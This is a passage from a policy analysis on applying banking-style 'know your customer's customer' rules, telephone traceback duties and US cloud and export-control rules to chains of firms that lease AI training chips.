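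A duty to check every FBME customer might have exposed some of the false owners. But Deutsche Bank already knew enough to rate FBME as high-risk, and it could have closed the account at any time in those nine years. It had no set point at which unanswered questions obliged it to stop. Willkie's *Deutsche Bank settles AML failings with New York state regulators* (2020), a law firm's summary, similarly reports that the regulator faulted the systems Deutsche Bank used to identify and report suspicious activity and to block prohibited payments.

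FinCEN's 2016 rule included such a stopping point, for FBME alone. US banks had to look for indirect use of their accounts by FBME, using records they already kept in the normal course of business. If a bank had reason to believe that one of its respondents served FBME, it had to tell the respondent that FBME could not use the account. The bank could give the respondent a reasonable chance to correct the problem, but had to close the account if the respondent refused or couldn't give adequate assurances.

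Reaching a nested bank this way took little effort. FinCEN estimated that each institution would need about an hour to send the notice, and respondents didn't have to sign a certificate. Software that already screened payments for sanctioned names could also screen for FBME. The method works only once a government has a name to publish, and only while that name still appears in the payment records. Regulators still use it. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Targets MBaer with Most Severe Section 311 Measure* (2026) describes a similar cut-off that FinCEN proposed for MBaer Merchant Bank in February 2026.

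### Correspondents that left

Strict treatment of correspondents may also drive them out of the business. Using records from the Swift payment-messaging network, the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of cross-border payments rose.

FATF calls it de-risking when banks drop whole countries or classes of customer to avoid a risk instead of managing it. A correspondent has to check the owners, business and controls of a small respondent in much the same way as those of a large one, but earns far less in fees from it. If the checks cost more than the fees bring in, closing the account is the cheapest option, even if nothing is wrong with it.

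The diligence rules' share of the decline is harder to determine. FATF surveyed banks and money-transfer firms in late 2015, and its 2016 guidance lists several causes: low profits, fear of fines, damage to reputation, changing appetite for risk, conflicting sanctions rules and confusion about "know your customer's customer". It also cites an industry survey in which some banks said they had ended relationships for profit reasons alone. FATF concludes that rules against money laundering are one factor among many, but it doesn't estimate their share. FATF may have reason to play down the effect of rules it wrote, and banks may prefer to blame a regulator for what was partly a commercial choice.

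Economists at the Bank for International Settlements reported in 2020 that correspondent banks had withdrawn more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance. This fits the view that diligence rules mattered, but it doesn't show whether banks dropped only bad respondents, as the rules intend, or also dropped good ones because of the country they were in.

JPMorgan's case connects the two more directly. Its main US regulator criticised its due diligence in early 2013 and ordered improvements. JPMorgan said that year that it would spend $4 billion on compliance, and Berthelsen recounts that it also dropped higher-risk clients from its correspondent business. One was Danske's Estonian branch, which kept its access to dollars because Deutsche Bank went on serving it for another two years. According to OCCRP's account of the order, Deutsche Bank cleared more than $267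 billion for the branch between 2007 and 2015.

FATF also warns that payments cut off from banks may move, unmonitored, into channels with little or no regulation. It adds that respondents may close their own riskiest accounts to look safer to the correspondent, which passes the exclusion down the chain. A lessor could treat small resellers in much the same way.

### Matching banks to firms in the compute chain

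| Banking | Compute | What matches |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondent A | Lessor L | Supplies the service and can withdraw it, but has no contract with the user |
| Respondent B | Reseller R | Sells on the service and knows the customer |
| Nested bank C | A second reseller, between R and D | Knows the customer and has no contract with the supplier |
| B's customer | Developer D | Uses the service |
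| Payable-through account | L's servers, if R gives D the login details | The user reaches the supplier's service directly |
| Shell bank | A reseller without staff or premises | Offers a contract with nobody substantial behind it |

The basic example has one reseller, so R's contract with L is like an ordinary correspondent account. It would become nested if R sold to a second reseller that sold to D. Under the US rule, L would have to ask R about further resellers only if R were in a higher-risk group. Under FATF's approach, R would have to disclose them whatever its risk, and L would need some way to notice if R didn't.

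H has no obvious place in the table. Its closest equivalent in banking is the landlord of the building where A keeps its computers, and no banking rule requires the landlord to know who A's customers are. The banking comparison therefore doesn't show whether H should have duties, and any case for them must be based on what H can see and stop.

The row for payable-through accounts is the most awkward for L. In banking, these accounts are a special arrangement that calls for extra care. On bare metal, direct access is normal, because someone has to log in to the server and install software, and D does this unless R does. L can't easily rely on FATF's reassurance that nobody needs to check a customer's customer, because FATF's demands are strictest when the customer's customer has direct access, as D usually does. Applied faithfully to bare metal, the FATF standard would have L keep procedures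 for identifying D, and have R hand over D's documents when L asks.

A processes each cheque that a customer of B writes on a payable-through account, but L handles nothing when D starts a training job. L would therefore take on the stricter duty without the information that helps A perform it.

### Resellers without a licence

Recommendation 13 assumes that a regulator supervises B. A asks how good that supervision is and whether any authority has investigated B. Under the US rule, A also considers the quality of the legal regime in the country that issued B's licence. Most compute resellers have no comparable licence or supervisor. L can look R up in a company register and on sanctions lists, but it can't ask what an inspector found in R's customer files because no inspector has examined them.

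This considerably weakens the borrowed rule, and it also weakens the questionnaire. L could send R a version of the Wolfsberg form, but R's answers would deserve less trust than a bank's. A respondent bank that lies to its correspondent may lose its licence and with it the whole business, while a reseller that lies to L risks one contract and perhaps a lawsuit in another country.

The FBME case shows that licences can be overrated, though. FBME had a Tanzanian licence and a regulator in Cyprus, and FinCEN says it ignored instructions from the Cypriot central bank to fix its controls. The central bank found the false owners and missing addresses, but its inspection began in June 2014, after Deutsche Bank had processed almost all of the $618 billion. The €1.2 million fine came in December 2015. Supervision eventually produced evidence that Deutsche Bank couldn't have collected from outside,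 but far too late to justify Deutsche Bank's trust in the meantime.

The ban on shell banks is also hard to apply to compute. It depends on whether the bank has real management in the country that licensed it and whether it belongs to a supervised group. Neither criterion means much for a firm that needs no licence. A compute rule based only on premises would catch honest resellers whose few employees work from home, while a dishonest reseller could comply by renting an office for the price of a few hours on L's cluster. A better test might be whether R can name the people who decide which customers to accept, and whether L can speak to them. But FBME would have passed even that test, since it had managers, branches and $2 billion in assets. A ban of this kind excludes shell companies but doesn't address the bigger problem of substantial firms with bad customers.

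### Half a million payments and one lease

FATF can exempt A from checking B's customers because A sees every payment. A's records show the amount, date and recipient, and usually the payer's name, and A can compare these with what B said to expect. L and H have no comparable records. They might be able to tell from their readings that someone is training a model, but not that D is doing it.

For a training licence, watching R's servers for large, steady workloads is at least roughly equivalent to watching B's account. An export control depends on D's identity and owners, so L would be like a correspondent bank that knows the total leaving B's account each month but can't see individual payments. If a rule for such a control excused L from checking D because L monitors R, no one but R would check D's identity.

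A regulator could partly make up for this by requiring every order for compute to name the end user and its country, just as payment instructions carry the names of payer and recipient from bank to bank. L could then compare those names with a sanctions list and search its existing records for a name the government had published, as US banks did for FBME. The names would still be only as reliable as R's checks, and FBME's transfers show how easily a middleman can fill in the wrong details.

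L, however, has far fewer transactions to check than a correspondent bank does. Deutsche Bank processed 478,379 payments for FBME alone. L has a single lease with R, for 1,024 chips over three months, and R probably has one customer or a handful on a cluster of that size. The practical objection to knowing your customer's customer is that a correspondent may have thousands of respondents, each with a great many customers. This objection is much weaker for L, which could ask R for D's name, owners and purpose before the lease begins and have a member of staff read the answers in an afternoon. For large leases, then, a compute rule could reasonably go further than the banking rule does. The objection still applies almost in full to single chips that a marketplace rents out by the hour.

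Separating customers is easier with hardware too. L could adapt FATF's idea of separate accounts by requiring R to keep each large customer on its own servers and to tell L which servers those are. If L later had doubts about one customer, it could reclaim that customer's machines and leave the others running.

### Stopping a lease halfway

A payment takes seconds or days. By the time A questions it, the money has usually gone, so A's response can only affect the next payment. A lease gives L time to act, so L can still prevent most of the computation after letting D in. In the 90-day example, D performs about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. If L became suspicious in the first week and took the servers back on day 14, D would have performed only about 1.1 × 10^24, less than a sixth of the total.

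D would keep whatever it had saved by then, including a partly trained model that it might finish elsewhere. FBME kept its dollar access for five years after JPMorgan left, because Deutsche Bank stayed. If L takes its servers back and tells nobody why, R can look for another lessor, and L will have achieved only a delay. The length of the delay depends on how quickly R can find another 1,024 chips, which would be difficult in a shortage and easy in a glut.

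Stopping may also cost L more than it costs a correspondent. A bank with thousands of respondents may lose little by dropping one, but if R rents all 128 of L's servers, L loses all its income from the cluster and still owes H for space and power. Deutsche Bank hesitated for years over a client that can't have been essential to it, so a regulator shouldn't expect L to end the lease promptly on suspicion alone. A fixed rule would help, such as requiring L to suspend service if R doesn't answer a question about D within a set number of days.

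FATF's advice on closing accounts would need changing for this purpose. It recommends milder steps first, such as limiting services, and says that correspondents should consider giving notice so that the respondent can find another bank. Limiting services would work well here, since L can take back half of the servers and leave the rest while it waits for answers. Giving notice suits banking, where it protects ordinary people who would otherwise be unable to receive wages or send money home, but 30 days' notice would let D run another 2.4 × 10^24 operations, a third of its planned total. L would do better to suspend the servers at once, let D retrieve its data if the law allows, and restart them if R's answers prove sound.

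## Passing checks to a reseller and relying on its answers

If L suspends D's servers while it waits for R's answers, the outcome depends on what R knows and whether R has to share it. The law could arrange this in several ways, which differ mainly in who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose D showed R forged company papers and R believed them.

Under delegation, R checks customers for L, to a standard set by L or the law. L is responsible for supervising R properly, and one good forgery might not count against it. Under reliance, L has its own duty to know D and meets it by accepting checks that R has already made. L is then responsible for missing the forgery, as if its own staff had examined the papers. Under traceback, L doesn't need to know D. Each firm records its own customer and names that customer when an authority asks, so L only has to name R, and R is responsible for missing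 the forgery.

### Delegation in the 2024 cloud proposal

The US Commerce Department drafted detailed rules for delegating customer checks in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same.

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could catch up. Some rented through resellers that kept no record of who they were. The order required the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying foreign customers. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, Commerce had 180 days to propose them. Commerce took three years, and by then President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of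 October 2023 had added requirements for foreign resellers and for reports on the training of large AI models.

Four definitions decide which firms in a chain would have had duties:

- Infrastructure as a service is a product that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, on which the customer can run software of its own choice, including an operating system.
- A US provider is any US person that offers such a product. This includes the foreign branches of American companies but not their foreign subsidiaries.
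- A US product is one that a US person owns or that operates on US territory.
- A foreign reseller is a foreign person that opens an account for the service in order to supply some or all of it to somebody else.

The rule clearly covers bare metal. The first definition includes machines dedicated to one customer and gives "bare-metal servers" as the example. It also includes unmanaged services, where the provider only keeps the product available. L therefore couldn't avoid the rule by pointing out that R or D controls the operating system.

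Colocation almost certainly falls outside the draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes services whose customers pay for access to hardware they don't control, whereas H supplies space and power but no processing, and L manages its own hardware. In one of the draft's examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment in somebody else's building. The company must report the training, and the example assigns the building's owner no duties. The draft doesn't exempt hosts by name, though, and if H also rented out a few servers of its own, it would be a provider for those.

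### What L would have owed for R

Suppose L is American and R is foreign. R would need a written customer identification programme. Before opening D's account, R would have to collect D's name, address, country of incorporation, beneficial owners, contact details, source of payment and the places where D would use the service. It would also have to log the IP addresses D connected from, with dates and times. R could verify D's identity through documents or by other means, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" that it knew who D was. R would also have to specify in the programme when it would refuse or close an account.

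L would have to make sure that R had such a programme and followed it. L would certify this to Commerce every year, list all its foreign resellers, and hand over R's written programme within ten days of a request.

L would learn from this how R checks its customers, but not who they are, so it would not have D's name. R would also have to protect its customer files from third parties unless the access was lawful or consistent with the rule, and it might use that duty as an excuse to refuse if L asked to see D's file.

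L could learn D's name through a separate duty to report training. If R knew that D was training, or could train, a large model with potential for malicious hacking, R would have 15 days to send L a report. The report would identify D and its owners and estimate the number of operations and the start and finish dates. L would then have to file it with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security left the technical threshold to be set later. If it had copied Executive Order 14110's figure of 10^26 operations, D's 90-day job would have reached about 7 per cent of the threshold, and L would not have received a report.

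If L had evidence that R had no programme or wasn't following it, L would have to take steps to close R's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that R hadn't fixed the problem, or if continuing it raised the risk of malicious use. The draft is unclear about when the 30 days begin. Its introduction appears to count from the day L receives the evidence, but the rule itself counts from when L knows that R has failed to fix the problem. The rule sets no deadline for the fix, so on a 90-day lease, R could keep promising improvements until D had finished.

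The procedure for missing training reports suits a lease better. L would ask R for written proof that it had complied or fixed the problem, suspend the service if later evidence showed that it hadn't, and resume service only after receiving adequate assurances.

Commerce could also have acted against R directly by banning or restricting accounts for a particular foreign person or country, much as FinCEN did with FBME. But providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, twice the length of D's lease.

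### Who pays if R gets it wrong

L would break the rule by continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that had no working programme. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If R paid L a hypothetical $3 per chip per hour, the 90-day lease would be worth about $6.6 million and the maximum civil penalty about $13.3 million. For wilful violations, the draft allowed criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

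L couldn't protect itself by choosing not to find out, because the draft defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability and wilful avoidance of facts. But nothing in the draft makes L liable merely because R misidentified a customer. If R followed a sound programme and D's forgery was good, L could produce the programme, R could show that its belief was reasonable, and perhaps nobody would be held responsible for the mistake. That may be fair to both firms, but it gives L little reason to want more than the minimum checks from R.

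If R had been American, it would itself have been a provider, with the full duty to identify D. It could have agreed to adopt L's programme instead of writing its own, but it would still have had to do the checking. It is less clear whether L would also have had a duty. According to the rule's introduction, a provider needn't verify an American customer unless the customer resells part of the account to a foreign person. The rule's text omits that exception for resale and exempts any account whose holder and owners are all verified US persons.

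The duties are less clear if there is a second foreign reseller between R and D. R would have to identify the second reseller as its customer. L's duty covers foreign resellers that it contracts with or that it enables or "otherwise" allows to resell, which probably includes a firm L has never dealt with. But the draft doesn't specify how L would find out that such a firm exists.

The exclusion of foreign subsidiaries could also let a corporate group change its duties by changing which of its companies owns the hardware. If L's American parent had a Singapore subsidiary that bought its own chips and rented them out there, the subsidiary wouldn't be a provider. If the subsidiary rented the chips from the parent instead, it would seem to count as a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to supervise it.

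### Comments, costs and current status

Commerce received 21 comments on an earlier outline in 2021. Many respondents wanted "provider" defined as broadly as possible, while others wanted to exclude cloud companies that sell only ready-made software or development platforms. Several argued that covering foreign subsidiaries would exceed the executive order, and Commerce accepted this. Some doubted that the checks would work, since capable hackers would evade them. Most expected the checks to burden providers.

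Industry groups returned to the subject after the 2024 draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged the objective behind identification duties for providers and resellers. BSA, a software industry association, asked for changes to the identification programme (Inside Cybersecurity, *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements*, 2024).

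Commerce asked how providers would investigate a foreign reseller, what contractual problems they would face if they dropped one, and whether small resellers would struggle to write a programme.

Commerce also had very little idea how many resellers there were. Its Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between 25 and 1,837 US firms might be affected, at a total cost of $270,672 to $171.7 million. The lower count assumes there are no domestic resellers. The upper count adds every US telecommunications reseller, because Commerce had no figures for cloud resellers. Commerce couldn't estimate the number of foreign resellers, since only the providers had that information. The annual lists would have given the government its first proper count, which would have been useful even if R's checks were poor.

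Commerce considered leaving out small firms but decided that unregulated access through even a few of them could let attackers in. A provider could apply for an exemption from running an identification programme if it had good measures against abuse, including effective oversight of its resellers. It could also seek an exemption for a particular foreign reseller. Training reports would still have been compulsory.

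President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the explicit instruction to regulate foreign resellers and collect training reports. That revocation did not cover Executive Order 13984, which mentions foreign persons who act as "a lessee or sub-lessee", so Commerce might argue that it still supports some duty to check resellers' customers. The draft cites Executive Order 13984 as a legal authority but not 14110, which would help that argument a little.

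No final rule appears to have followed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as neither enacted nor finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, although the entry's summary relies on a copy from March 2025. L therefore has no duties to the US government under the draft today.

### Reliance and the supervised third party

Reliance is well established in banking. If a customer of one bank wants an investment account at another, the second bank may accept the first bank's identity checks, so the customer doesn't have to produce the same papers twice.

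Under FATF's Recommendation 17, as published in CFATF's *Recommendation 17*, countries may let a bank rely on a third party to identify the customer, find the beneficial owners and understand the purpose of the relationship, but not to monitor the customer over time. The bank must obtain the necessary information immediately and satisfy itself that it can get copies of the documents on request. It remains ultimately responsible for the checks. If the customer used a forged passport, the bank answers to its regulator, even if it has a claim against the firm that missed the forgery.

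The third party must also be supervised. Better Regulation's *Annex 1 Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020), guidance for banks, describes reliance on financial institutions and certain other businesses and professions that are supervised or monitored for compliance with money laundering rules.

Correspondent banks don't normally need reliance for nested accounts, because they have no duty to identify the respondent's customers. Similarly, L would need reliance only if the law gave L a duty to know D. L would then have to get D's name, owners and purpose from R at the start, which the 2024 proposal would not have required.

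Since most resellers have no supervisor, a rule that strictly copied Recommendation 17 would stop L from accepting R's checks, and L would have to examine D's papers itself. That is manageable for one large lease. A marketplace that rents out single chips would save far more by relying on its resellers' checks, but a government would first have to create a supervisor for those resellers.

A government could drop the supervision condition and rely on L's liability instead. L would then have a strong reason to test R's work, for example by looking D up in a company register or calling one of its directors. But liability for R's mistakes may also lead L to refuse small resellers, as some correspondent banks refused small respondents. Delegation gives L less reason to refuse them, because L can defend itself by showing that it supervised them. The choice depends partly on whether the government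 worries more about letting in bad customers or shutting out honest resellers.

R also has a commercial objection. Once L knows D's name, L could offer D the same servers without R's margin. A rule could restrict the file to L's compliance staff, but in a small company the compliance officer may also be the sales director.

Chip sales already involve something close to reliance. Under the remote-access rule, exporters are expected to obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

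### How telephone companies trace a call

A phone call may pass through several companies, and the one that delivers it often can't tell who made it. Under US rules against illegal robocalls (automated or recorded calls), each company must know which company handed it the call, but not every company has to know the caller.

Suppose a woman in Ohio reports a recorded message from a fake tax office. Her phone company looks up the call by its time and finds that it came from a carrier in Texas. That carrier names a gateway provider, a company that brings foreign calls into the US network. The gateway provider names a foreign carrier, and the inquiries continue until one company can name a customer. A consortium called the Industry Traceback Group makes many of these inquiries.

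In 2023 the FCC, the US communications regulator, extended several duties of gateway providers to other phone companies. Every voice provider must answer a trace request within 24 hours and know the providers that send it calls, according to the synopsis in the Federal Register. JSI, a telecommunications consultancy, adds that the answer must identify the provider that sent the call directly to the company. The deadline took effect on 8 January 2024 and replaced a looser duty to respond "fully and in a timely manner". Repeated delays can lead to enforcement.

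These duties are part of a wider set of calling rules. The main section, available online as eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, begins with limits on automatically dialled and prerecorded calls.

If the FCC notifies an originating provider of illegal traffic, the provider must block that traffic and anything substantially similar. If it doesn't, the FCC may require every provider immediately downstream to block all of its calls, including legal ones, which would leave it with very little to sell.

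The company that accepted a customer is responsible if the customer check turns out to be wrong. A phone carrier that relays a call is responsible for its own records, its dealings with the company that sent it the call, and what it does after a warning, but it doesn't have to guarantee the caller's identity.

In 2021 the Industry Traceback Group traced illegal robocalls to 347 providers responsible for transmitting them, including 111 gateway providers and 115 foreign companies where calls had originated. But many trace requests went unanswered. Among providers that failed to respond, the tenth with the most failures accounted for 48 per cent of the total, and more than two-thirds of that tenth were foreign.

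Those figures predate the universal 24-hour deadline, so they can't show whether it helped. A count of traced companies also doesn't show that people received fewer illegal calls. The scheme is still running. In March 2026, the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026) invited evidence for the annual report that a 2019 law requires.

A robocall's recipient can complain and say when the call arrived, but a training job has no such recipient. A compute trace would therefore have to begin with a reading from H's power meter or L's network, a tip from an employee, or a finished model that must have needed more computation than its developer was permitted to use.

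The blocking sanction also requires a list of the companies that must do the blocking. Phone providers file details of their efforts against robocalls in an FCC database, but no similar database exists for lessors of AI chips. With such a list, a regulator could tell every lessor under its authority to refuse R, which would keep R from moving D's work to another lessor after L took its servers back.

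### Tracing D through the chain

Suppose a regulator learns at noon on a Monday that somebody is training an unlicensed model in H's building. The regulator knows which part of the building they are using and on which dates. The law gives each firm 24 hours to answer.

| Firm | Question | Record it must hold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Who had these racks? | Tenancy contract, dated plan of racks and circuits, power log | L |
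| L | Who had the servers in them? | Serial number and rack position of each server, lease, handover and return dates | R |
| R | Which customer was using them? | D's identity file, payments, servers assigned to each customer, login addresses and times | D |
| D | What were you running, and for whom? | Job logs, contracts with anyone to whom D sublet the servers | Itself, or another customer |

H names L by Tuesday noon, L names R by Wednesday, and R names D by Thursday. D could perform about 2.4 × 10^23 operations in those three days, roughly 3 per cent of its planned total. The regulator could also tell L on Wednesday to suspend the servers without waiting for D's name.

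The trace works only if neighbouring firms can match their labels. H may identify equipment by rack and circuit, while L's lease may list only serial numbers, so L needs a record of which server stood in which rack. R needs to connect L's serial numbers to its own customers' accounts. Dates matter just as much, because if L moved a server from one reseller to another mid-month without recording it, the trace could lead to an innocent firm. If R put two customers on one server, it needs to know who was using it when.

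The firms also have to keep these records long enough, and the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed two years after an account is closed or last used. The sentence that sets this period names only US providers, but elsewhere the draft requires foreign resellers' programmes to meet the requirements of the same paragraph. A final rule would need to settle whether the period applies to foreign resellers, because R holds the only file on D, and a model may become public long after its developer has returned the servers.

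H, L, R and D are all in different countries, and a regulator can't simply order a foreign firm to reply by tomorrow. The telephone rules partly deal with this by giving duties to the gateway provider, and the 2024 proposal made the US provider responsible for its foreign resellers. If L were the only one of the four within the regulator's reach, L could write the duty to answer into its lease with R and suspend service if R didn't answer within 24 hours. H's help would be less important if the regulator could identify L's servers some other way.

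### If R has vanished

If R has closed its website and emptied its office, the trace stops at R on Wednesday because nobody there answers. L still has the lease, the names of the people who signed it and the details of the bank account R paid from. R's bank may have records of D's payments to R, and D's own bank should have checked who D was. An investigator could trace the payments, but this could take months if the banks are in different countries.

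If L runs the network, it may also have logged the outside IP addresses that connected to the servers. These could lead to D's office, or to a privacy service that D used to hide its location.

The prospects are better if D is still using the servers. L can suspend them without deleting anything and leave a notice telling the user to get in touch. An honest developer with a half-trained model on the disks would probably call within the hour, while a dishonest one might abandon the model, particularly if it had saved a copy elsewhere, but at least the training would stop. L can't do this after the lease ends, because it will normally have erased the disks for the next customer.

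L could avoid much of the problem by obtaining a copy of D's file before handing over the servers, as a bank must obtain the information when it relies on another firm's checks. If R feared losing its client, R could leave the file with an independent custodian who would open it only if a regulator asked or R stopped answering. But the copy would preserve only what R believed, so if D had used forged papers, the regulator would have the name of a fictitious company by Thursday and would still have to follow the payments.

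## Responsibility by possession: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

An investigator who follows the payments from R to D is looking for a name that L could have asked for before it handed over the servers. Since 19 November 2026, US export law has given L a reason to ask, because the new duties bind whoever has the chips, including a firm that had no part in buying or importing them.

These duties come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public could comment on it. The accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around limits on American chips by renting them in third countries, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council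 directed and wrote the rule. In its guide *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets their role as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing the rule.

### The 12 million threshold

The central provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. A firm needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

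A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. D could therefore be a Singapore company with a Singapore office and still be covered. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). BIS decides applications case by case.

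A B200 counts for 36,000 TPP, so the 334th chip crosses the threshold:

333 × 36,000 = 11,988,000

334 × 36,000 = 12,024,000

L rents out whole servers of eight chips, so D could have up to 41 servers without crossing the threshold. The full cluster, at 36.9 million TPP, is about three times the threshold. With Nvidia's older H100 chips, the crossing point would be 758 chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

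Forty-two B200 servers draw at most about 0.6 megawatts. According to the same article, BIS advised exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, more than five times the load of L's whole cluster. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. These figures measure different things (the size of a site, a year's shipments and covered companies' access), but the new rule plainly reaches much smaller operations.

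TPP doesn't account for time, so the threshold, read literally, applies to 334 chips for an afternoon but not to 333 chips for ten years.

Covered companies may rent any amount of compute without a licence for one use, a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. The system must be designed and used exclusively for that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the TPP and the checks it made. Systems that generate text, images or code don't qualify for the exemption. A cluster used both to rank videos and to train a chatbot would need a licence, but on bare metal L couldn't inspect the software to find out.

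Even an honest operator might hesitate to use the exemption. Katten warns that the rule's preamble, which gives operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, seems to contradict the rule's text.

### What the supplier must find out

Suppose a distributor is about to sell L the 1,024 chips for installation in H's building. Under a note to section 744.24, the distributor is expected to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers.

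If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law treats this as a red flag and presumes that the distributor knows of a prohibited use. Until the distributor resolves the red flag, it must hold the shipment or apply for a licence. Deutsche Bank had no similar requirement to stop in its dealings with FBME.

The licence trigger depends on headquarters and ultimate parents, but the required checks also cover control. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 30 per cent of D and appoints most of its directors. D may have no Chinese parent in the usual sense, but the distributor would still have to find out about the investor. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the note may extend "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day's summary goes further and treats any company that Chinese persons own or control as covered. Most of the other law firms describe only the narrower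 test, so a developer with a large Chinese minority shareholder can't be sure whether the licence trigger covers it.

A chain of firms creates a further difficulty, because the note refers to "the foreign data center" as if it were one company with a list of customers. H's list contains only L, L's contains R, and only R's contains D. If the distributor asked only H or L, it could get a truthful answer and still miss D, the company the rule is about. Collecting all three lists is safest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, since the rule covers services that covered companies receive through intermediaries.

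The earlier AI Diffusion Rule included a programme for approving data centres in advance. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that BIS redesigned the programme because one company may own the building, another guard it, a third own the chips and a fourth use them. The November rule withdrew the programme along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

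If the distributor ships without a licence because none is needed, it must send L a notice that a later change to a restricted use would need a licence, that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain it, and that L must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. L might not receive a notice for chips it bought before 19 November, but the rule applies to those chips too.

If H's building were in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, shipping the chips there would require a licence, whoever rented them. BIS considers these five countries likely places for chips to be diverted. Shipments to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports.

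### A change of use without a change of place

The distributor's checks may be accurate on the day of the sale and out of date six months later. Say R's first customer is a Canadian university. When the university leaves, R rents the servers to D, whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The chips have not moved, and H, L and R have the same roles as before.

BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that this holds even if the equipment stays in the same building under the same operator. The licence requirement also binds whoever possesses the equipment, even if they took no part in the original export.

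This approach has a clear advantage over duties that depend on contracts. If L sold its servers to another lessor, the duty would pass to the new owner with the chips, even though the distributor would have no contract with that owner. A company also can't avoid the duty by buying through a foreign subsidiary. The 2024 cloud proposal left out the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, but according to WilmerHale, the November rule has no exception for data centres that American companies operate abroad.

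The disadvantage appears when several firms each have some hold on the same chips, as H, L and R do. This section next covers the second provision that might apply to D, then each firm.

### Using more than half of a data centre

Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS says this wording covers chips sent on such a company's behalf even if somebody else receives them. The company might be the real buyer or the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, which BIS defines as using more than 50 per cent of the data centre's total compute.

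The 50 per cent test has no minimum size, so the two provisions catch different arrangements. In each of these cases, D is a covered company:

| D's B200 chips | All B200 chips in the data centre | D's TPP | D's share | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | 5.4 million | 75% | No | Yes |
| 300 | 1,024 | 10.8 million | 29% | No | No |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 36.9 million | 10% | Yes | No |
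| 1,024 | 1,024 | 36.9 million | 100% | Yes | Yes |

The result depends on whether "the data centre" means H's building or L's cluster. If the building houses nine other clusters of the same size, D could rent all of L's chips and use only a tenth of the building's compute, but all of the cluster's. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) describes the test in terms of the exclusive or primary user of "the item" and questions whether companies can still rent bare-metal servers to covered users. On that reading, D would meet the test by renting a single eight-chip server, because nobody else uses it. Steptoe's reading is probably too strict, since the preamble refers to the computing capacity of the data centre, but it matters a great deal to a lessor that rents out only dedicated servers.

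BIS also claims that section 744.23 has always had this meaning, which would make some leases from before November 2026 evidence of past violations by whoever exported the chips. It asks companies that have broken the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable, and Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

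The lawyers have good reason to be cautious, because the 2023 wording didn't mention remote access. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still describes the earlier rules as arguably leaving remote access open. An exporter who sold chips in 2024 could reasonably have thought that renting them out was lawful.

### Lessor L

From here on, suppose that D's ultimate parent is in China and that D wants all 1,024 chips. L's position is the clearest of the four. L owns the chips, can reclaim them and decides who may lease them, so if it knew the servers were for D, it would need a licence before letting R provide them.

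L doesn't know who D is, and R may prefer to keep it that way. Steptoe read the note on customer checks as binding data centres as well as suppliers. An end user's refusal to provide information is also a red flag, and it may count as knowledge on the data centre's part. If it does, R's refusal to name D would oblige L to stop.

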